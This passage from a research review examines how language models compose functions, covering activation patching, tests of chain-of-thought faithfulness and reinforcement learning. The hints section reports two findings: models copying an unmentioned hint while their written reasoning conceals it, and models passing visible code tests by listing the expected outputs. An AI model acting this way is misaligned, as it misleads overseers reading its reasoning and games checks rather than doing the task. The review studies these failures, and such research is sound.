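r' = the base run's answer       P* = probability after patching
```

If the source's answer rises from 1% to 3% and the base run's answer falls from 60% to 30%, the effect is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The model would still give its original answer despite this seemingly large effect. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a patch as successful only if the model outputs the source's sum.

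In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the network, at the last token of the prompt, accounted for 40.2% of the combined effect of all the MLPs at every token, measured on a logarithmic scale. These MLPs might have been contributing either the numbers in the question or the result. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of prompts with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The share fell to 4.4%, so these MLPs evidently contribute the result. Patching the earlier attention layers, which bring the numbers to the last token, had much the same effect in both experiments.

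The researchers also tried questions with two operations, such as subtracting the ratio of two numbers from a third. GPT-J answered fewer than 10% correctly. They fine-tuned the smaller Pythia 2.8B until it reached about 40% accuracy, and the share of the effect from its late MLPs at the last token rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. This shows where the final result enters the calculation, but not whether the model worked out the ratio first. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that this method finds components that can produce the right output but isn't suited to finding intermediate steps.

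The method would be more useful for studying composition if the paired problems had the same final answer but different intermediate results. For instance, 10 - 6/2 and 9 - 8/4 both equal 7, but their ratios are 3 and 2. If a patch transfers only the ratio from the second problem to the first, the answer should become 10 - 2 = 8.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results directly inside Qwen2.5-14B and three other models. They took a vector from the model's run on an expression such as 3 + (6 - 2) and inserted it into a run on 0 + (0 - 0). If the model then output 4, they counted the vector as containing the intermediate result.

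In Qwen2.5-14B, both intermediate and final results appeared only at the last token of the prompt, from about layer 31, so the model didn't store 4 at the closing bracket and read it later. For some kinds of expression but not others, the signal for the intermediate result faded as the signal for the final result grew, which suggests that later layers turned the intermediate result into the final one. A stronger test would change the 4 to another number in the original problem and see whether the answer changed to match.

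Models can also use intermediate results that a person wouldn't look for. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path approximates the sum as near 92, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. A search for the carried 1 taught in school might find nothing, even though the model combines partial results.

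The researchers tested one of these partial results with an intervention. The component for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation, because the model adds the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 = 18 does.

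Lindsey and colleagues have less direct evidence on composed arithmetic. For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", they traced how the features for 4 + 5 both pushed the model toward answering 9 and fed later steps that led to 27. They did this in a simplified replacement for the model, and they treat such traces as hypotheses to test in the model itself. They say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

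*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found a closer link between internal mechanisms and accuracy than Khandelwal and Pavlick did. It identified a set of components for handling numbers in each of 13 models. The researchers gave each model a version of a problem with a flipped sign, then restored those components to their values from the original problem. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have answered the problem correctly. This test measured how much the components affected the answer, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick's signal measured only how visible a value was.

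### When an intervention changes nothing

An intervention can fail because the model doesn't use the value, or because the researcher changed the wrong thing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two failed attempts to find a simple causal role for carries in addition. One changed a learned set of directions in the model's vectors, and the other transferred short stretches of the residual stream between runs. According to the paper, these failures don't show that the network lacks information about the carry.

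Merin dealt with this by testing interventions on networks where the right result was already known. Some of the arithmetic experiments removed both the copies of the input numbers and the final answer from the patched signal, leaving only 35% to 54% of it. In small networks known to use an unwritten value, the same kind of intervention worked reliably only when at least 55% of the signal remained. The null results from those arithmetic experiments were therefore inconclusive, which is one reason Merin then replaced whole vectors.

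Patching an internal vector can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't need that vector. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examined latent reasoning models, which work through extra internal vectors instead of writing out their reasoning. On tasks that involve following links in a graph, patching those vectors had almost no effect. On arithmetic, patching them into runs with corrupted prompts did the most to restore correct behaviour in three of the models. Yet when the researchers removed the vectors, one of those three got better at arithmetic.

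## When a model writes out intermediate results, does its answer depend on them?

A model's answer usually depends on the intermediate results it writes out if it couldn't have found the answer without writing anything down. When two small models did long multiplication and chains of lookups, changing one written value changed the answer to match in about three quarters of cases. The answer depends much less on the written results when the model can also get it directly from the question, as strong models often can for short programs.

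### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write their working before the answer, in a space they called a scratchpad. One of their tasks was polynomial evaluation, which they based on the Saxton dataset:

```
Evaluate -7*x**2 + 7*x + 5 at x = 1

-7*x**2:   -7
7*x:        7
5:          5
total:      5
```

With four worked examples in its prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model got 8.8% of these problems right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it used a scratchpad. A smaller model fine-tuned on the task got 31.8% right when it answered directly and 50.7% with a scratchpad.

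Scratchpad training also gives a model more information, because the training examples include every step and not just the answer. To test whether this explained the gains, the researchers took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. The earlier training did not help significantly, so the models evidently needed to write out the steps when solving a problem.

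That doesn't show that the answer depends on each value in the scratchpad. In another experiment, the model predicted the output of Python programs by writing out the variables after every line. The best version got the output right on 46.0% of examples and the whole trace right on 41.9%, so about 9% of its correct outputs came after a trace with a mistake. Some of those mistakes may have been harmless, such as a wrong value for a variable that the program never used again. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but doesn't check the steps between them.

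### Correct steps, valid steps and steps that matter

A written step can be correct, it can follow from the steps before it, and the answer can depend on it. These are separate properties. Here are three ways a model might work through the functions from the start of the report, with x = 1:

```
                                 f(x)    h(f(x))    g(h(f(x)))
All steps correct                  5       -33        -235
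One mistake, the rest follows      6       -38        -270
-33 is correct but doesn't follow  6       -33        -235
```

In the last line, -33 is the right value for the problem, but h(6) is -38, so the model can't have got -33 by applying h to the 6 it wrote. None of the three lines shows whether the answer depends on the value written for h(f(x)). To test that, an experimenter could change -33 to -34 and see whether the answer becomes 7 × (-34) - 4 = -242.

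Researchers often ask another language model to judge written reasoning, which at best tests whether the steps are correct and follow from one another. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measured how well such judges do this by replacing one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems with an illogical one. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best judge overall, recognised 92.0% of the illogical steps and wrongly rejected 10.4% of the original steps. When given a whole solution, it located the illogical step only 68.0% of the time, and it reported an error in 40.4% of the solutions that had none.

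Mittal and Arike call this property "causality", but even a perfect judge couldn't establish from the text alone that a step caused the answer, because a model could reach an answer first and then write a correct derivation of it.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. In one test they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. In another they inserted a mistake, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed.

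The last two columns below summarise how often the answer changed, averaged over where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake. A score of 0 means it never changed:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
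| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the logic questions, the answers depended on the reasoning even though the reasoning barely improved them.

The low scores for easy science questions were almost inevitable. If a model is wrong 4% of the time both with and without reasoning, the two answers can differ on at most 8% of questions. The test therefore can't show whether the model would use its reasoning on questions that require it.

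The same problem affects the paper's best-known result, that larger models depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models also depended less on their reasoning as they got larger and as the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without the reasoning, which would explain both trends.

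One of their examples shows why it helps to know which answer an edit should produce. The problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20%, and the model correctly worked out that 20% of 30% is 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. If it had chosen the original answer, 7.2%, which is closer to 6%, the test would have counted the edited step as ignored even though the model had used it.

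The researchers also replaced the whole chain of thought with dots, which didn't improve accuracy over answering directly. Rewording the chain of thought made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computation or a hidden code in the wording. The result with dots may not hold for newer models, since Greenblatt found that filler text helped some of them.

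### Written values as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, used tasks where every edit has a predictable result. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. The model could barely solve the larger problems without written steps. Reducing those steps to only numbers and symbols did not hurt its performance.

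They then changed one number in the working and let the model continue. In this example, they changed the first carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4:

```
                      original           after the edit
3 × 7 = 21            write 1, carry 2   write 1, carry 4
9 × 7 + carry         65                 67
8493 × 7              59451              59471
```

The model wrote 59471, as expected if it used the new carry. Across 9,999 such edits on four-digit multiplications, the final answer matched the prediction 7,383 times, or 74%.

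In about half of the 2,616 failures, the model took a shortcut. When it was multiplying 7967 by 1000, for example, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model changed the next digit to match but still wrote 7967000 as the product. It had evidently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1, without assembling the result from the digits. In another 767 failures, the model added the partial products incorrectly. It may have used the edited number in these cases and made an ordinary arithmetic mistake, so 74% could understate how often it used the written values.

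However, some edits changed the final result in the working, which the model only had to copy into its answer. Successes on those edits don't show whether the model passes a value from one calculation to the next.

The edits worked more often on the grid problem, but that comparison may be misleading. The intermediate results there are a table of the best sum for reaching each cell, and many cells aren't on the best path. In the paper's sample problem, changing the top-right entry from 163 to 199 leaves the correct final answer at 498, so a model that ignored the edit would still give the predicted answer.

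### Patching a written step

When researchers edit a model's written steps, the model can detect that they no longer match the question. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) avoided this problem in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by leaving the text unchanged and patching the model's internal vectors at the written step.

Their questions are chains of two to six lookups among made-up names, and the prompt lists all the facts. Here is a two-step version with invented names:

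```
Facts:   The guard of Dovo is Melk.     The tutor of Melk is Tarn.
         The tutor of Pid is Sorn.

Who is the tutor of the guard of Dovo?

Original run:           Step 1: Melk    Step 2: Tarn    Answer: Tarn

Counterfactual run:     the prompt now gives Dovo's guard as Pid
                        Step 1: Pid     Step 2: Sorn    Answer: Sorn

Patched run:            the text still has "Step 1: Melk", but the vectors
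                        there come from "Pid"
                        Predicted answer: Sorn
```

The fact about Pid is in the original prompt too, so the model can reach Sorn if it takes Pid from the patched step. The researchers counted a patch as successful only if the model gave exactly the predicted answer. They also edited the text of the same steps, changing "Melk" to "Pid", so that they could compare the two methods:

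| Intervention | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a written step | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Edit the text of a written step | 88.2% | 67.6% |

In Qwen3-4B, putting the same vectors at a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Patching a step after the model had given its answer never changed anything. Patching had the strongest effect in the early and middle layers and no effect by layer 20 of 36, presumably because information from the step had already reached later positions in the text.

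The researchers also patched the fact in the prompt and let the model write all its steps again, which produced the predicted answer 83% of the time. They treat 83% as the maximum that patching could achieve and conclude that the written steps account for about 96% of it. But 76.9/83 is about 93%, and even the best layer's 78.3% is only about 94% of the maximum.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on written steps. On matched items, it gave a score 11.4 percentage points higher than patching did. The gap was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points for two steps compared with 6.6 for six. But patching may understate the dependence, because they replaced the vectors at only one layer at a time, and information about the original name could still reach later tokens from earlier layers. The two scores are probably best read as low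 and high estimates of the dependence.

Qwen3-4B's success rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length, while Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains. The researchers interpret this drop as a sign that, as problems get harder, the smaller model writes out steps that its answer doesn't depend on.

Ordinary lookup errors could explain some of that fall. After a patch to the first of six steps, the model needs five more correct lookups to reach the predicted answer. The researchers used only runs with a correct answer in the right format, so the model could follow the original chain, but it may not have been able to follow the altered one. When the researchers edited the text instead, Qwen3-1.7B also scored below 50% on six steps, even though the altered name was written out.

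The length of the chain also changes what the test measures. The last step is the answer itself, so patching it tests only whether the model copies it. That step is half of a two-step chain but only a sixth of a six-step chain.

Keeping only the correct runs left 224 of 250 questions for Qwen3-4B but only 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The results therefore don't cover runs in which the written steps went wrong, and the smaller model had far more of these.

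### Changing a program's trace

The lookup questions use made-up names and require no calculation. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four more realistic tasks, each with an intermediate structure that fully determines the answer. For CRUXEval, this structure is a trace of the program's variables. For RiceChem, a chemistry grading task, it is a checklist with points for each item.

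The researchers first checked whether a model's answer agreed with its own trace or checklist. They then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. If the model had got the structure right, the edit made it wrong. If the model had got it wrong, the edit corrected it. This table shows how often the answer agreed before the edit, and how often it agreed both before and after:

| Model | Program: before | Program: both | Grading: before | Grading: both |
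|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32% | 22% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 60% | 43% | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 55% | 30% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 66% | 24% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 74% | 16% | 83% | 70% |

The largest Qwen3 model's answers matched its traces most often but followed edits to those traces least often. Among the 74 programs where its first answer matched its trace, its answer followed the edit in only 16 (22%). Based only on the answers given with unedited traces, it would have appeared to rely on its traces more than any other model.

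Somov and colleagues suggest that the stronger models work out the output directly from the code, which is still in the prompt. That would explain why grading differs, since a total is hard to guess without adding up the points. The models wrote these structures with Qwen3's longer reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

In a further experiment, the models passed the trace or checklist to a tool that calculated the answer. The gap between the two scores almost disappeared in most cases. With the tool, the system as a whole depends on the written structure, but the model only has to copy it. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would use the structure when calculating the answer itself.

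Models also followed edits that spoiled a correct structure more often than edits that fixed a wrong one. This may be partly because the questions with fixed structures were harder, since the researchers could fix a structure only where the model had made a mistake.

### Does the influence fade along the chain?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in a model's confidence, which can reveal an effect even if the answer stays the same. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's margin, meaning how far the score for the right answer exceeds the score for the best wrong one:

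```
influence = (margin before - margin after) / |margin before| × 100

margin falls from 4 to 1:    (4 - 1) / 4 × 100  =   75
margin rises from 4 to 6:    (4 - 6) / 4 × 100  =  -50
```

On GSM8K, the primary-school mathematics problems, the average score was about 96 for two models and 61.5 for Google's Gemma 2 (9B). On logic puzzles with up to 16 steps, Gemma scored -52.5 while answering 99% correctly. Corrupting its reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer, so its answers clearly did not depend on that reasoning in the normal way.

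The paper's main claim is that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and that the steps after this "reasoning horizon" contribute little or even do harm. The paper's own figures don't fit this well:

| Task | Steps | Peak for Llama 3.1 (8B) | Peak for DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | Peak for Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
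| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks are in the stated range. In two cases the peak is at the last step, so there are no later steps where the influence could fade.

The method also makes it hard to separate a step's influence from its position. When the researchers corrupt step 10 of 12, the nine correct steps before it may already be enough to give the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing the corrupted step without deleting the rest. The models could also write no more than 10 to 30 tokens, too few for most of these chains, so they seem to have received the reasoning in the prompt. A model may use supplied reasoning differently from reasoning it generates itself.

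### Hints that never appear in the working

The tests so far measure whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, but it may also depend on something the model left out. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, studied this with the Saxton module on multiplying and dividing several numbers. To each question they added the hint "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number that was correct 75% of the time. They then trained Gemma 3 (1B) by rewarding correct answers.

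A model can get 75% of these questions right by copying the hint, without calculating any intermediate results. Under ordinary training, accuracy levelled off at about 75%. The model increasingly followed wrong hints, but its written reasoning seldom mentioned them.

Jia and colleagues use three conditions to describe what went wrong. P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

```
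Sufficient:   C is enough to determine A                    H(A given C) is low
Complete:     once C is known, P adds nothing about A       I(P; A given C) ≈ 0
Necessary:    changing C changes A
```

H is the measure of uncertainty from the section on failures, and I is how much knowing P would reduce that uncertainty. Copying a hint without mentioning it breaks the second condition, because the hint in the prompt affects the answer but isn't in the reasoning.

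Their best remedy was to let only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to parameter updates. The model then mentioned the hint much more often and got more questions right when the hint was wrong. In a similar experiment on repairing code, models learned to pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs. The same remedy didn't stop this, but it did make the trick appear in the written reasoning.

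The researchers also found that a plausible measure of how much a model relies on its reasoning can rank models in the wrong order. When a hint changed the answer to a science question, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when they hid the chain of thought and measured how much the answer shifted, Qwen3-8B appeared to need its reasoning less. A measure based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as expected. The acknowledgement rates are only a rough check on either measure, because a model can acknowledge a hint without using every step of its reasoning.

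### Why the tests disagree, and when ignoring a step is right

Suppose a model has written -33 for the second value in the example with f, h and g, and an experimenter changes it to -34. The model's next move can mean several things:

| The model's answer | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| -242 | It used the edited value |
| -235, without comment | It recalculated the value, or never used it |
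| -235, after writing that h(5) is really -33 | It read the edited value and corrected it |
| -238 | It used the edited value but forgot to subtract 4 |

A test that checks only whether the answer changed counts the first and last rows as dependence, while a test that requires the predicted answer counts only the first. Neither test distinguishes a model that did not use the step from one that corrected the mistake in it.

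Text editing can also give a high score when the model got its original answer without using the written step. Once "Pid" is in the text, the model may reread it and continue from there. This still shows that the model can use a written value, which is what a scratchpad is for, but not that it did so before the edit. Corrupted text is also unusual input, and it may confuse a model in ways unrelated to the step. Patching avoids the visible contradiction, but it creates a mixture of vectors that never occurs in a normal run.

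There is a good argument that models should sometimes fail these tests. If a user asks what a program prints and the trace contains a wrong value, the right answer is still the program's actual output. A model that checks the trace against the code and ignores the error is reasoning well but would score badly in *Breaking the Chain*. Dziri and colleagues found correct multiplications with wrong steps, and in some of these the model may also have corrected for an earlier error.

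This argument doesn't fully explain the low scores on programs. Somov and colleagues also told Qwen3 (8B) to treat the edited trace as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" if it conflicted with anything else, and its score stayed at 30%. Training it on examples that followed the edits raised the score only to 37%. The instructions settled the conflict, so the model no longer had a good reason to ignore the trace. It may have been unable to continue the program from the altered value, or it may have kept calculating from the code as it normally would.

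If a model ignores a step it wrote, its answer didn't depend on that step, even when ignoring it was right. The disagreement is over whether this is a fault. It often isn't for a user who wants the right output, but it matters more to someone who reads the trace to learn how the model got its answer, or who corrects a value and expects the answer to change.

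## Does learning the parts teach a model to combine them?

Learning the parts is usually not enough. In most of the experiments below, models that could apply each function alone failed on chains of functions until they had practised on some composed tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can provide that practice and extend it to longer chains. But the model has to solve a composed task at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward.

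Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates the ability to compose or only strengthens an ability the model already has. Much of the argument is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did much better than their base models at pass@1, but the base models often caught up when given many attempts. On this view, training makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally, without adding a new ability.

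### String functions learned one at a time

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 string functions. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so Llama 3.1 (8B) couldn't guess what they did. In the first stage, the model solved single-function problems with the function's code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and solutions. This method is called rejection fine-tuning because it rejects wrong solutions. From then on, the model had to remember what each function did.

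One prompt in the second stage asks for func_2(func_16(x), 3), where x is "tiheass". The function func_16 removes any letter that repeats the one before it. Another of the 25 functions repeats a string a given number of times. If that one is func_2, the steps are:

```
func_16("tiheass")     ->  "tiheas"
func_2("tiheas", 3)    ->  "tiheastiheastiheas"
```

The second stage used either reinforcement learning or more rejection fine-tuning. It drew on only some of the functions, and the test used chains of the others. Yuan and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, report roughly these accuracies:

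| Second stage | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | 90% | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | 15% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | 2.6% at most | – |

If errors on each function were independent, a model that gets single functions right 90% of the time would get 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three right. Compared with this independence baseline, the first row shows a clear failure to combine functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs helped a lot, even on chains longer than any the model had practised.

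The new ability still weakened as more functions were combined. A score of 64% on pairs would follow from 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four. Longer strings may explain some of the shortfall. For example, one function puts brackets around every character, which gives the next function a much longer input.

Yuan and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. In the models without reinforcement learning on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for instance by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none did, and the most common error was misapplying a single function.

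This suggests a simpler explanation of the result. The first stage fine-tuned Llama on about 116,000 examples, each using a single function. It may have learned to apply one function and stop, even though it had presumably seen many nested function calls in pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning on pairs removed that habit rather than teaching composition from scratch. Testing Llama before fine-tuning on pairs, with the code in the prompt, would help settle this.

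The researchers' main argument that the skill is new comes from pass@k. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. On one and two functions the lead shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found. But a growing lead doesn't rule out strengthening. Suppose training raises the success rate on a kind of problem from 0.01% to 1% per attempt:

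```
                  before      after       lead
1 attempt          0.01%        1%      about 1 point
1,024 attempts       10%      100%      about 90 points
```

Here the lead grows enormously even though the model could already, very rarely, solve the problems. Sampling cannot easily distinguish a new ability from one that appeared extremely rarely before, and in practice the difference may not matter much.

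The training on strings also helped with a different task, Countdown, where the model must reach a target using each given number once. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one solution is 95 + 18 - 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, both without any Countdown puzzles. A model with the string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. So the model seems to have learned something general about working through several steps, but it could use this only with parts it already knew.

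### Chains that never got started

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a result that they describe as "in tension" with this one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where sums start again from 0 at 11. The prompts gave the numbers scrambled names, so the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic alone. Without the scrambling, a problem with two parts looks like this:

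```
Part 1:   5 × x = 4          x = 3      (15 - 11 = 4)
Part 2:   z + x = 1          z = 9      (12 - 11 = 1)
```

Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared two versions of a model. They used supervised fine-tuning to train both on ordinary problems with two to five operations, but trained only one on two-part problems as well. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version already trained on two-part problems improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all. They conclude that reinforcement learning "does not learn composition from scratch".

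However, neither version was entirely new to composing functions. An ordinary problem might be to take 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4, which is already a chain of functions. The second version lacked practice in using the answer to one sub-problem to solve another.

Reinforcement learning also helped the model solve longer versions of these ordinary chains. One version of the model had learned to find an unknown number by working backwards from the result. On problems with six to nine operations to undo, its accuracy rose from 39% to 96% after reinforcement learning on problems of that length. When reinforcement learning used problems with two to five operations instead, accuracy on the longer problems fell to 26%. Yuan's model, by contrast, got better at chains of three and four after practising only pairs.

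### What could explain the conflict?

The likeliest explanation is that one model had some successes to learn from and the other had almost none. Both studies used reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference between them and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yuan and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 8. This is how often a group would contain at least one success:

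| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

Yuan's model practised on two-part problems, which it could already solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy's model started with problems of three to five parts, some of them with two operations each. A model with no experience of joining parts may almost never have solved such a problem, and a few two-part examples could have raised its success rate enough for learning to begin. Starting Krishnamurthy's reinforcement learning on two-part problems would be a simple test of this explanation. Yuan's model was also larger (8 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion) and had more practice problems (50,000, compared with 1,024).

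Qu generalizes this. Before training, a researcher should measure whether the model can do each part and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it does both, reinforcement learning can make its successes more common. If it can do the parts but almost never produces a complete solution, it first needs easier combinations, worked examples or rewards for intermediate steps. If it can't do the parts, it should learn those first.

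In Qu's experiments on three small models, some versions could do every part reliably but didn't improve, because they never found a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on composed tasks fixed this.

Learning separate skills first can also help a model combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models that started with supervised fine-tuning on separate skills with models that started with supervised fine-tuning on composed tasks. After reinforcement learning on the same composed tasks, the models that had learned the separate skills generalised better. Too much supervised fine-tuning on composed tasks made models overfit to the combinations they had seen.

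### Skills that don't plug together

*OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark, looks like strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't teach composition. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills, with each skill in separate problems, and then tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems rose little or not at all in most cases.

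In one example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

```
x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1   =  (x^2 + 1)(x^3 - 1)
x^4 - 3x^2 - 4        =  (x^2 + 1)(x^2 - 4)

greatest common divisor:  x^2 + 1
```

Training brought no improvement on this combination. Feeding the output of one practised skill into the other wouldn't solve the problem. The polynomials share the factor x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that looked for shared real roots would find 1 for the first polynomial and 2 and -2 for the second, and wrongly conclude that they have no common factor. The model has to adapt the idea of a common divisor to polynomials.

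Sun and colleagues chose such problems to exclude anything a model could solve by applying two skills in sequence. Their test is therefore harder than function composition, and failing it is weak evidence that a model can't compute g(f(x)). Some of the individual skills were also weak. Accuracy on pattern matching rose only from 6% to 22%, so a model would probably fail most problems that need it.

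Two pairs of skills were exceptions, with gains of 7.5 and 15 percentage points on their combined problems. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced one skill with a related one, which suggests that it helps if the skills are closely related to the combined problem.

*OMEGA* doesn't contradict Yuan's results, either. Its training never rewarded the model for combining skills, and Yuan's model also failed to compose functions after reinforcement learning on single functions. Yuan and colleagues make the same point.

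### Practising steps or whole tasks

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of practice directly. They used operations on data structures, the arrangements that programs use to store information. This is a composed task on a list, with positions counted from 0:

```
start                       [1, 2, 3]
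insert 4 at position 2      [1, 2, 4, 3]
delete position 0           [2, 4, 3]
insert 5 at position 1      [2, 5, 4, 3]
```

One model had reinforcement learning on single operations and another on whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. He and colleagues describe each task as a dependency graph, much like Dziri's computation graphs, and they tested three levels:

| Level | Example | What it adds |
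|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Insert one item after another | Many steps in a row |
| Multi-skill chain | Mix insertions and deletions | Switching between functions |
| Branching graph | Build a segment tree, which combines results for the two halves of a list | Going back to results from earlier branches |

The models trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30. Training on whole tasks improved performance on those tasks and usually helped with single operations as much as training on them directly. Training on single operations gave small gains on single-skill chains and almost none on the other two levels. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and two other models showed the same pattern on multi-skill chains.

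The difference was largest on branching graphs, but the comparison there isn't quite fair. All the models were already close to perfect on the single operations. When nearly every attempt succeeds, this kind of reinforcement learning has almost no differences between attempts to learn from, so the model that practised single operations may have barely changed. Its poor score on whole tasks therefore shows that being good at the parts isn't enough, but it is weak evidence of what learning the parts further would do.

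A whole task also contains several operations, so an equal number of training steps gave the other model more practice at each operation.

### Compounding errors and unfamiliar situations

He and colleagues explain their results with a bound on how often a model can fail a composed task:

```
chance of failing the whole task  ≤  C × error rate on single steps

                                  average number of times a situation occurs in a correct chain
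C = the largest value of          -------------------------------------------------------------
                                  share of single-step training examples with that situation
```

A "situation" here means an operation and the input it receives. If single-step training contains every situation in the same proportions as the chains, C is the number of steps, and errors compound in the ordinary way. A model with a 1% error rate on single steps then fails on at most 20% of 20-step chains.

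Suppose 1% of the training examples involve an unusual situation, such as deleting from a very long list. A model that gets all of these wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 1%. But if every 20-step chain contains one such deletion, the model fails every chain. For that situation, C is 1/0.01 = 100, so the bound is 100%.

This can happen easily because each step of a chain creates the input for the next. Twenty insertions in a row produce a long list, even if single-step training mostly used short ones. A branching graph may also give the model several possible next steps, which never happens in single-step training. The bound gives no guarantee in such cases.

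Going from whole tasks to single steps is easier than the reverse, because the first step of a chain is a single-step task. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets 90% of chains right must get at least 90% of the first steps right. Its accuracy on other single steps depends on how much they resemble those first steps.

This is a convincing reason why learning the parts well doesn't guarantee combining them well. But a bound only limits how badly a model can do, so it doesn't prove that the models in the experiments failed for this reason. Checking that would require testing whether their first mistakes tended to occur in situations that were rare in their training.

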